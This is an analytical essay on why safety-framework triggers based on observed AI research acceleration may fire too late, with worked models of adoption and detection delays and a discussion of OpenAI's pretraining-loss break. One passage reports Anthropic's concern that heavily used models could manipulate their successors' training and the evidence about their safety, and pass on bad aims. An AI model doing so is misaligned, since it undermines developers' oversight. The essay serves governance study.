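# Why observed AI research acceleration is a lagging trigger for safeguards

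## Triggers based on faster AI research

Several companies that build advanced AI models publish safety frameworks, which set out in advance which capabilities or events call for which precautions. Some of these frameworks call for stronger precautions once AI has measurably sped up the developer's own AI research. Those precautions may come too late, because a developer needs time to notice the speed-up and may meanwhile have used the model responsible to build the next one.

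A framework of this kind pairs triggers with safeguards. A trigger, or threshold, is a condition that requires the developer to add safeguards once a model or the company meets it. Safeguards are measures against severe harm, which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines as harm that kills or seriously injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. They include protecting a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned, so anyone who copies them has the model), monitoring how people and programs use the model inside the company, and delaying development. Developers do not apply every safeguard from the start because safeguards have drawbacks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, and Google's *Frontier Safety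 Framework* (2026) requires the case for tighter security to outweigh its "costs to innovation".

Most triggers concern what a model can do, which a developer can test before release. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that it did. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The conclusion that Astra met the threshold called for stronger safeguards, and OpenAI reached it while still preparing the release.

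A trigger based on faster research depends on whether the company's work has sped up, which testing the model alone cannot establish. The matter is also fairly pressing. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports OpenAI's figure that its AI agents now do three days of work for every one that its human researchers do. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published later the same month, includes building an automated AI researcher in the company's plan for the next period, along with finding ways for people to stay in the "self-improvement loop".

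### Why faster research counts as a risk

OpenAI's framework acknowledges that faster AI research brings benefits sooner, but warns that new capabilities and risks could emerge too quickly for its current oversight to find and reduce those risks, including risks to human control of the AI itself. If a new generation of models takes four weeks instead of twenty, testers have a fifth of the time before the next one arrives. AI may speed up testing too, but not necessarily by the same factor, and laws and institutions move more slowly still. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) raises the related concern that if AI research moves fast enough, every other threat in the policy, including biological and chemical weapons, could develop very quickly.

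Theft is a separate concern because a thief could use a model that speeds up AI research to build something stronger, which makes the model worth more than its present abilities suggest. Google reasons that unrestricted access to such a model could help a hostile actor develop more powerful models and other dangerous capabilities, with lasting effects on society's ability to adapt to AI and govern it. Google also sees a reason for moderation, since it expects acceleration to come from systems of models built into a company's workflows, so the weights alone would give a thief only part of the benefit.

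A model might also interfere with its successor, the next model, which a developer builds partly with the present one's help. Anthropic points out that AI systems used heavily inside AI companies could have the opportunity to manipulate how their successors are trained and deployed, and also the evidence about whether those successors are safe. A model with bad aims, whether someone gave it those aims or they arose by accident in training, might pass them on. This danger depends less on speed than on access and trust, and Anthropic gives it a separate threshold with no speed condition.

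### Potential, realized and observed acceleration

"AI speeds up AI research" can mean at least three things, and the argument about late triggers depends on the differences between them. Suppose a company starts using a new model internally in January. If every team used it as fully as is practical, research would run twice as fast, which is the model's potential acceleration. In April, some teams give the model whole experiments to run, others use it only to write code, and a few barely use it. Research runs 1.3 times as fast as it would without AI. This is realized acceleration, and it exists whether or not anyone has measured it. In July, the company compares its recent results with its earlier record, adjusts for new chips and new staff, and concludes that AI has made research about 1.2 times as fast. This estimate is the observed acceleration.

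Suppose a company's framework calls for stronger safeguards once observed AI research acceleration reaches a factor of 1.5. Its model's weights have not changed since January, and the model could have doubled the pace of research all along, but by July the trigger has still not fired. A thief or a more eager competitor with the same weights might have got more out of them. Observed acceleration lags behind a model's potential because of two delays. The adoption delay runs from a model's first internal use to its full effect on research, and the detection delay runs from a real speed-up to when somebody judges the evidence sufficient. The observed figure can also be too high, in which case the trigger fires early or for no good reason.

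Productivity gains are also easily confused with faster AI progress. An increase in the work done per researcher need not raise the rate of AI progress by the same factor. An early 2026 version of Anthropic's policy described AI that would compress "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that readers could take this as a doubling of researchers' productivity, and clarified that it meant a doubling of the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities.

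The current policy illustrates the difference with numbers. In its example, a developer in an ordinary year trains with three times as much computing power as the year before, and better algorithms get three times as much out of each unit of it. Together these make a 9-fold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, and because the gains multiply, the result is a 9 × 9 = 81-fold effective scaleup in a single year, rather than an 18-fold one. In general, if the baseline year multiplies effective scale by *g*, then a year of progress at *r* times the baseline rate multiplies it by *g* to the power *r*.

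Anthropic does not extend its example to the case where AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress but does nothing for the supply of chips. In that case, algorithms improve 9-fold in the year while computing power still grows 3-fold, so the effective scale-up is 27-fold. Because 27 is 9 to the power 1.5, progress runs at one and a half times the baseline rate. To reach 81-fold, or twice the baseline rate, with the same growth in computing power, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three times their usual pace. Doubling the research work also does not necessarily double algorithmic progress, because experiments still have to wait for computers. Anthropic notes in a footnote that, in general, doubling the inputs does not necessarily double the rate of progress. The figure that Kahn reported, three days of AI work for each human day, is therefore striking as a measure of work,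 but it does not by itself show how close a company is to a trigger based on the rate of progress.

### What three frameworks require

The wording of these triggers matters, and it keeps changing. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026, ending with version 3.4. In late July, Google DeepMind still listed version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, as the newest. Constantin reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, whose version 2 dates from April 2025. No replacement for any of the three texts appears to have come out by early December.

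Google's trigger, "ML R&D acceleration level 1" (machine learning research and development), is the most plainly backward-looking. A model reaches this level if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and AI progress has sped up substantially from historical rates as a result. Google does not quantify "substantially". For such a model it recommends security level 3, on a scale that it aligns with one from the research organisation RAND. Measures at this level may include preventing anyone from gaining access alone, hardening infrastructure and preventing the removal of data. Google may judge a different level adequate, for instance if it matches what others apply to similar models. It also requires a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases the model or puts it to high-risk use inside the company.

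Read literally, a threshold based on observed acceleration can be reached only after somebody has used the model to speed up research. The review that should come before high-risk internal deployment (use of the model inside the company that built it) can therefore cover only deployment after that use. Google's "alert thresholds" partly address this, since they should flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. For anyone concerned about successor models, a bigger gap is that Google requires the safety case for deployment but explicitly not for further development. Even if a trigger fired on time, the company could keep training the next model, subject to the security measures.

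OpenAI has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model meets the "High" level if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Reaching this level requires tighter security, because OpenAI thinks self-improvement may be starting to accelerate at this point and that large investments in safety research, operations and security must be well under way before the next level. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's determination that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has deployed externally to meet the High threshold. The threshold reads like a statement about impact on real work, but OpenAI relies at least partly on tests of the model to decide whether it has been met, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) has a section on these evaluations.

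Speed becomes a criterion at the "Critical" level. A model is Critical if it causes a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3, in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and does so "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the shortened interval, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 rate. In its framework, OpenAI calls this condition a "lagging indicator", so it already accepts that the evidence arrives late. Once the condition is met, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A halt loses much of its point if several generations have gone by before it starts, so this pairing of trigger and consequence is the hardest of the three to defend on timing alone.

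Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research met by "dramatic acceleration", which it would find if it were to "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. The rate must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it has seen sustained without them over at least three generations of models (Anthropic revised this part of the trigger in July 2026). It must also be plausible that the doubling comes in substantial part from automating research or engineering, rather than from more staff or computing power, such that continuing the trend would probably accelerate progress further. The word "expect" allows Anthropic to act on a forecast, which the speed conditions of Google and OpenAI do not.

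Anthropic's policy attaches both plans and conditional promises to this threshold. The company plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of how its models behave, risk reports reviewed by at least one disinterested outside party, and comprehensive logging of its AI development, with AI searching the logs for trouble. It recommends that the whole industry do much more, by making a strong argument that neither state-backed thieves nor malicious insiders could cause a catastrophe with the model, and that training has not given the model dangerous goals. Anthropic says it cannot commit to that standard unilaterally. But if it has or is about to have a model past the threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer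 believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors at this level can make such a case, it will delay as needed until its own risk reduction is at least as good as theirs.

The three speed conditions require very different amounts of acceleration. Anthropic's requires a doubling, while OpenAI's Critical level requires progress in a fifth of the time, or five times the rate. A company whose research ran at three times its old pace because of AI could therefore be well past Anthropic's threshold and well short of OpenAI's. The comparison is rough because OpenAI measures from 2024 and Anthropic from an estimate of progress without AI.

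### The capability clauses

It would be unfair to describe any of these frameworks as relying on observed speed alone. Each also has a clause about what a model can do, whether or not research has become faster:

- Google sets a higher level, with security level 4, for a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost.
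- OpenAI counts a "superhuman research-scientist agent" as Critical. This is the "leading indicator" beside the lagging one, and either suffices.
- Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five.

In principle, a developer could apply such a clause based on tests in a model's first weeks, so the objection that the trigger comes too late would not apply. But these clauses set a high threshold. A model might double the pace of research without replacing the whole research staff, because people would still choose the problems and judge the results. Google's ordering, which places acceleration one step below automation, is consistent with this. The speed condition therefore has to trigger safeguards for models that greatly speed up research but don't fully automate it.

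The clauses are also hard to apply. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post from May 2026, objects that OpenAI never defines "superhuman research-scientist". Models already outperform people at some narrow research tasks, and if the phrase means something different in kind, readers can't tell what would count. The objection seems right about the text. An undefined leading indicator cannot constrain anyone very much, so the policy relies more on the lagging one than OpenAI may have intended. Anthropic has had similar difficulty. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an older threshold for AI research ability, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. After the July revision, it said that the present threshold had also proven difficult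 to put into workable terms.

### The argument in four premises

The case against waiting for observed acceleration comes down to four premises.

1. Adoption takes time. A model that could speed up research a great deal does so only once researchers have taken it up and rearranged their work around it.
2. Detection takes more time. After research has become faster, the developer still has to tell the change from noise and from the effects of extra staff and computing power.
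3. During these delays the developer can build a successor with the present model's help.
4. Some safeguards have to be in place before that successor exists.

If all four premises hold, a trigger that waits for observed acceleration fires too late for the safeguards in premise 4. The first three reduce to a comparison of durations. Let *a* be the time from the model's first internal use until realized acceleration reaches the trigger level, *d* the detection delay after that, and *s* the time from first internal use until the successor is ready. The successor is ready before the trigger fires whenever *a* + *d* is greater than *s*. For example, if *a* is four months, *d* is three and *s* is six, the successor arrives a month before the trigger fires. *a* can be shorter than the full adoption delay, since the trigger level may be only part of the model's eventual effect. If realized acceleration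 never reaches that level, the trigger never fires, however much acceleration the model could have produced.

Better measurement could eventually settle how long each delay lasts, but it would not settle premise 4, which depends on which dangers come with a more capable successor and which come only with a faster pace of research. Someone could accept every delay in the list and still think that safeguards against the second kind of danger can wait until research speeds up.

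## Delays before a capable model speeds up research

After its training ends, a new model can speed up a company's research only once researchers have access to it, learn what it does well, and use it to produce results that somebody can build into another model. The first premise, that adoption takes time, depends on how long these steps take. AI companies have published a fair amount of data on this since June 2026, but most of it covers how much people use AI rather than what they achieve with it.

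### From first use to a better successor

Before a model can help with research, it needs to be able to read the company's code, start jobs on its computers and see the results, so the company has to build those connections and decide what to permit. Security rules, including those a safety framework requires, can slow this down. On 7 August 2026, after the preliminary evidence about Astra's cyber capabilities, OpenAI required researchers to run the model in higher-security environments. According to OpenAI's September report *Research acceleration* (2026), the computing power used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models of Astra's class fell by 59.2% in the following week, and teams moved most of the freed capacity to other models. Those figures cover training and experiments on Astra rather than its use as an assistant, but similar restrictions would probably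 slow down anyone who wanted its help.

Researchers then have to change their habits. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) tracks how the company's own staff took up Codex, its coding agent. An agent is a program in which a model uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. For the first few months after Codex came out, staff mostly stayed with ChatGPT. Through August 2025, the average worker used less than 10% of their tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) on Codex, and the average engineer did not shift most of their use to it until December. In the research department, median use in June 2026 was 56 times its November 2025 level.

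Researchers who use an agent for short pieces of code still have to learn to hand over longer jobs. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI needed at least one human intervention, so researchers could not rely on leaving the agent unattended. *When AI builds itself*, published by the Anthropic Institute in June 2026, reports that the success rate of Anthropic's model Claude on the most open-ended tasks staff gave it reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions and counted one as a success only if Claude clearly did the task without needing correction.

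Longer delegation should lead to more experiments, or better ones. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 than in any other month since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI says its computing power also grew significantly over that time, so agents may explain only part of the increase.

Finally, the results have to go into a successor's training run, and many promising ones never get that far. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which agents based on Claude worked on the open safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using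 roughly $18,000 of computing, but their result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic uses in production.

Some of the agents' help does contribute to new models. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's interviewees credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they were asked about, but said that Codex had helped generate key insights for the pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of GPT-6.2 Astra.

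### The effect of partial adoption

While only part of the work has moved to the model, the rest of the work limits the overall speed. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, and Anthropic applies it to its own organisation. Suppose that a share *f* of research time goes into tasks that a model makes *s* times faster. Work that used to take one unit of time now takes 1 − *f* for the tasks the model does not touch and *f*/*s* for the others, so the overall speed is

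1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

Suppose a model makes tasks five times faster, so *s* = 5, and researchers use it for a tenth of their work in its first weeks. The work then takes 0.9 + 0.02 = 0.92 of the old time, and research runs about 1.09 times as fast. When the share reaches 0.35, the time falls to 0.65 + 0.07 = 0.72 and the speed rises to about 1.39. At a share of 0.7, the time is 0.3 + 0.14 = 0.44 and the speed is about 2.27. The whole increase comes from wider use of the same model. To double research speed, the company would have to use the model for 62.5% of the work. If the share stayed at 0.35, no model could double the speed, because even one that finished its tasks instantly would leave 0.65 of the old time, for a speed of about 1.54.

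*f* is a share of the time that the work would take without AI, so it is easy to measure wrongly. With *f* = 0.7 and *s* = 5, the work takes 0.44 of its original time, and the tasks that the model speeds up account for 0.14 of that 0.44, or about 32%. A manager who looked at time sheets after the change might conclude that the model speeds up about a third of the work, when it speeds up 70%.

The formula also assumes that people go on doing the same tasks. A reader's comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objects to measuring the "fraction of work done by AIs" because having AI changes what work a company does. In an example from Anthropic, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But nobody would have spent four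 years on it, so counting them as time saved would greatly exaggerate the effect on research.

Even when the formula's answer is correct, it measures only the speedup in research work, and AI progress may speed up by less. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with six spent on work and four spent waiting for experiments to finish. With *f* = 0.7 and *s* = 5, the six weeks of work shrink to about 2.6, but the waiting still takes four, so the project takes about 6.6 weeks. That makes it about 1.5 times as fast as before, rather than the 2.27 times the formula gives. A shortage of computing power can also limit the speedup. Better-chosen experiments would increase it by getting more out of the same computers, but the formula leaves that out.

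### What the companies' figures count

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the November follow-up to the September report, sorts its measures into inputs, process and outputs. The division matters because the most striking numbers tend to be inputs.

OpenAI's figure for the ratio of AI work to human work that Kahn reported was 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in mid-August. Before June, the agents' total was lower than the humans'. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach adds as much to the total as one that finds a serious bug. The human total covers everyone in the research organisation, including managers and infrastructure staff. By October, according to The Rundown AI, the average had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, and more than two thirds of researchers had daily peaks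 that averaged at least four agents at once. Running agents side by side lets a researcher pursue more projects, but it does less to speed up a chain of experiments in which each one depends on the last.

Success rates are better evidence of whether the agents' time is useful. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the November estimates. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without human intervention 23% of the time in March and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The rates also varied by kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

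A rough calculation shows how much these success rates matter. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, handing it over and checking the result takes twenty minutes, and the researcher does the whole task by hand after a failure. At a success rate of 23%, the expected time is about 2.6 hours, so delegation makes the task only about 1.1 times as fast. At 46% it becomes about 1.5 times as fast, and at 79% about 3.1 times. This model is pessimistic, because real failures often leave something useful behind and people do other things while an agent runs. Still, it explains how a company could run far more agent-hours than human hours and speed up its research only modestly.

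Anthropic's best-known figures measure the output of code rather than research. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

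The share of code is also a poor stand-in for *f*. If writing code took 30% of an engineer's time and Claude did all of it instantly, the engineer would work only 1.43 times as fast, even though Claude wrote all of the code. In October 2025, a post on Redwood Research's blog guessed that an engineer whose code was 90% AI-written would be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people generate a lot of very low-value code with little effort. The models of late 2026 are much better, so the guess may be out of date, but the same reasoning still applies to any measure that counts lines of code.

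In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then a new model, as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, citing research by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that found developers can overestimate their own gains. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a similar survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions.

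The published number closest to *f* is probably an index that Anthropic has since built. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises, and the index weights tasks by how long they take people. Using that share as *f*, with *s* = 5, research would go about 1.26 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because the index leaves out tasks where Claude helps without leading, or smaller if supervision takes up much of the time saved. The index also relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

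### Better models or wider use

All these figures rose during 2026, but only some of the rise is evidence of an adoption delay. If research sped up because people made fuller use of a model they already had, a trigger based on results would have been late, because the model was capable of the speedup before the company achieved it. A speedup that came from a better model doesn't show that the trigger was late, since the old model may never have been capable of it.

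Tests that keep the task fixed can isolate the improvement in models. Anthropic gives each new model the same kind of task, making code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns against reading these numbers as real gains in training speed, because they depend heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. In another test, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked various models what they would have done next. A Claude judge preferred the suggestion from the best November 2025 model to the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and the suggestion from Mythos Preview 64% of the time. Every model was given the same moments,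 so wider use cannot explain the difference.

Gains from wider use are much harder to isolate. OpenAI's staff took up Codex while OpenAI was giving it stronger models and new features, so some of them may have been waiting for a better tool rather than learning to use the one they had. The rise from 23% to 46% is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Researchers may have changed what they delegate, as OpenAI cautions, and the models behind the agents improved over the same months. The value of the median researcher's daily use rose 62% between September and October, but OpenAI says such increases can reflect more expensive models and changes in how agents behave, as well as more activity. Anthropic's index covers a period in which the company released more than one new model.

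A cleaner study would follow one unchanged model in an unchanged tool for several months. Anthropic's chart of success rates comes closest, with separate entries for Mythos Preview during internal access and afterwards, but a change in the tasks people bring could also move the rate.

Even ideal data might not allow a neat division between the two terms of the formula, because a better model raises both. It does the old tasks faster and can take on tasks the old model could not do. The effect of each term also depends on the other. If a company uses AI for a tenth of its work, replacing a model with *s* = 5 by one with *s* = 20 raises the overall speed only from 1.09 to 1.10. At a share of 0.7, the same replacement raises it from 2.27 to 2.99. A company that gets a much better model before it has learned to delegate widely will therefore see very little of the improvement at first.

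### If adoption takes only days

The history of Codex may be a poor guide to how quickly companies will adopt the next model. In 2025, engineers first had to learn to work with agents. By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using agents every day, and someone who already does that can try a new model by selecting it in the same tool, which is already connected to their code and computers. OpenAI's legal, finance and recruiting departments switched to Codex later than its engineers did, but much faster once they started. On this view, the months of delay were a one-time adjustment that the leading companies have now made, and adopting the next model will take them days.

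This seems largely right about access and habits, and anyone who argues that triggers fire late should not assume that people will take another six months to start using the next model. But people may start using a model well before they use it as fully as is practical. In October, OpenAI's 90th-percentile researcher used $23,000 worth of AI a day at list prices, against $2,400 for the median researcher, and the ratio had been similar in August. Some of that gap reflects different jobs, and some of the heavy use may be waste, since researchers complained to OpenAI about "AI slop". But some of the gap probably comes from people who had yet to find out what the agents could do for them. A new model also changes which tasks are worth handing over, and researchers can only learn which ones by trying.

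Other steps would stay slow even if everyone made full use of a new model from the first day. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up. As of August, planning was a minimal fraction of what the company's agents wrote. At Anthropic, human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of the code, and staff now have far more ideas than the company can pursue. The pattern is similar in science generally, where more than 600 scientists surveyed for *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for checking what AI produces.

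Some of these bottlenecks only delay the model's effect on research, while others limit how large that effect could ever be. Anthropic can reorganise code review, for example, and has begun to, with an automated reviewer that would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. During that reorganisation, the model's potential effect is larger than its realized effect. A shortage of computing power, which enthusiasm and training can't fix, lowers the potential acceleration itself, so it gives no reason to think that a trigger based on observed acceleration is missing something. It is uncertain how tight these limits are, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's outside assessment of Anthropic found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

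Instant adoption helps the training run less than any other step. Suppose researchers find a better training method within two weeks of getting a new model and spend four more testing it at larger scales. The next large run starts in week eight and takes six weeks, so the first full model to benefit is ready in week fourteen, even though researchers adopted its predecessor immediately. Small experiments and partly trained versions would give earlier hints, but Google's and Anthropic's triggers concern the overall pace of AI progress, and a gain in overall capabilities is hard to establish before the successor is ready to test. Faster adoption would bring the successor forward, but the evidence of acceleration would still arrive at about the same time as the successor.

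## Recognising that research has become faster

A company cannot immediately tell that its research has sped up. Its next model may improve on the last by more than usual, but the size of the improvement has always varied. The company needs several more models to tell a new trend from one good result. It then has to work out how much of the change came from AI, and how much from new chips, new staff or human research that finally produced results.

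### How long a doubling takes to show

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models from different years on one scale. The top score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. If that rate suddenly doubled to 28 points a year, the best model a month later should be only about 1.2 points above the old trend, much less than the ordinary variation. For a record-setting model in mid-November 2026, Epoch AI gave a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1, a range as wide as eight months of progress at the usual rate.

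Suppose an analyst gets one reading a month, and readings typically land 3 points above or below the trend. The analyst fits a straight line to the readings since the change and compares its slope with the old one. The scatter makes the fitted slope somewhat wrong, and its standard error is the typical size of that mistake. A common rule is to accept that the rate has changed once the slopes differ by at least two standard errors.

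Let *T* be the number of months since the change, σ the scatter, δ the increase in the monthly rate, and *z* the number of standard errors required. The standard error of the new slope is roughly σ√(12/*T*³), so the difference should pass the test when

*T*³ = 12*z*²σ²/δ².

Here δ is 14/12, or about 1.17 points a month, *z* is 2 and σ is 3, so *T*³ is about 317 and *T* is about 7 months. Taking readings every *k* months instead multiplies the right-hand side by *k*, so a reading every two months lengthens the delay to about 8.6 months.

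The analyst could get an answer sooner by assuming that the new line starts where the old trend ended, which leaves only the slope to estimate. The 12 in the formula then becomes a 3, and the delay falls to about 4.3 months. But a one-off jump would then look like a faster trend. If one model came out 3.5 points above the old trend, and its successors kept that lead while progress continued at the old rate, the analyst would wrongly detect an acceleration after about four months.

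The 3-point scatter is only an illustration. Epoch AI's published scores and trend line imply a scatter of about 1.2 points among record-setting models, with a new record every 1.7 months on average. The table gives the delay in months for both cases.

| Scatter and spacing of readings | New line fitted freely | New line starting from the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points, monthly | 6.8 | 4.3 |
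| 3 points, every two months | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| 1.2 points, every 1.7 months | 4.4 | 2.8 |

The last row is probably too optimistic for a company judging its own pace. The record-setting series includes a model only if it beats every earlier one, so weak releases never add to the scatter, and the series draws on several companies' models. In 4.4 months, the series yields two or three readings, too few to check whether the scatter has changed.

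The formula is also optimistic because it assumes that the rate changes all at once on a known date, that the analyst knows the old rate exactly, and that the errors in different readings are independent. An analyst who does not know the date has to try several, and one may pass by luck, so the test should be stricter. With *z* = 3, the seven months become nine. Even if every assumption holds, seven months gives only an even chance of passing, because random error is as likely to lower the fitted slope as to raise it. For a nine-in-ten chance, the analyst must wait about nine and a half months. A developer has one advantage over outsiders, because it can test unfinished models every week. But versions from the same training run share most of their strengths and flaws, so ten of them provide much less information than ten separate models would.

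Larger speed-ups can be detected sooner. With monthly readings and a 3-point scatter, a fivefold rate would pass the test in under three months, while a 50% increase would take nearly eleven. Fivefold is the speed condition in OpenAI's Critical level, but OpenAI also requires the pace to last for several months.

Passing the test also shows less than some triggers require. When a doubled rate first passes, the interval around the estimate still runs from about one to about three times the old rate. The developer can be fairly sure that the rate has changed, but the true factor could easily be 1.3. If the true factor is 2, ruling out anything below 1.5 takes the same eleven months. And if it is exactly 2, more data will never reliably put the whole interval above 2, so a developer whose threshold is double the old rate has to act on its best estimate or wait indefinitely. Google asks for a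 "substantial" speed-up without giving a number, so it has no fixed level to compare an estimate with.

Even a clear break in the trend does not identify its cause. In April 2026, Epoch AI published a study of the acceleration that came with reasoning models, about nineteen months after the first of them. Within the same few months, companies had increased their use of reinforcement learning, and models had started to write out their reasoning and use more computing power on each answer, so the data did not show which change was responsible. One of the study's four measures, based on machine-learning tasks in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning may not have focused on such conditions. A company that relied on that measure alone would have missed the acceleration that was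 clear in the others.

### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Outsiders learned of a far sharper break in OpenAI's pretraining loss about nine months after it began. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published the company's internal record of the loss on 22 November 2026. Pretraining loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the decision to publish had taken some thought because the figures show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands.

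The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured them all on the same text, which was taken from its own codebase and kept out of training. Two days later, in an analysis for METR titled *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. If the losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

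The measurement is open to some doubt. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, mentions that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the figures may not correct for this. Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had only a small amount of text to test on. But the tokenisation change cannot easily explain a break in 2026, since it came two years earlier. The post doubts that the break is an artefact, which seems right given how large the break is.

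OpenAI must have known much sooner than November. Cotra and Denain date each model by its release, but a developer can measure loss during pretraining and has the final figure well before release. The first base model on the steeper line came out in February, so OpenAI probably had its loss in late 2025 or January. At that point it knew it had one unusually good model, but recognising a faster trend takes more than one. OpenAI released further models in March, April and July. If several of these had newly trained base models, it could probably have recognised the new trend by the summer, a few months before anyone outside. It also had an even better internal model, which METR left out of the fit.

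Even if OpenAI had recognised that loss was falling faster, it could not have concluded from this alone that AI was the reason. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a series of short forum posts, gives a simpler explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research, and then used computing power it had previously been unable to use well. gw calls this "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out.

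The long flat stretch before the break supports gw. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that pretraining had barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so the ratio of seven partly reflects how slow that period was. The timing also fits poorly with an explanation based on AI. Much of the research behind a model released in February must date from 2025, and the average OpenAI engineer did not shift most of their AI use to Codex until December of that year. AI help is more plausible for the later part of the fall. Staff credit Codex with some of the insights behind GPT-6.2 Astra, but nobody outside the company can say how much of the improvement came from them.

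A faster fall in loss need not mean equally fast progress in what models can do, and the ECI shows no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a hypothesis METR published on 5 December to explain the gap. METR suggests that models differ in how much they gain from producing more output, and that loss does not capture this. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had published the company's own loss curve the day before in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes next.

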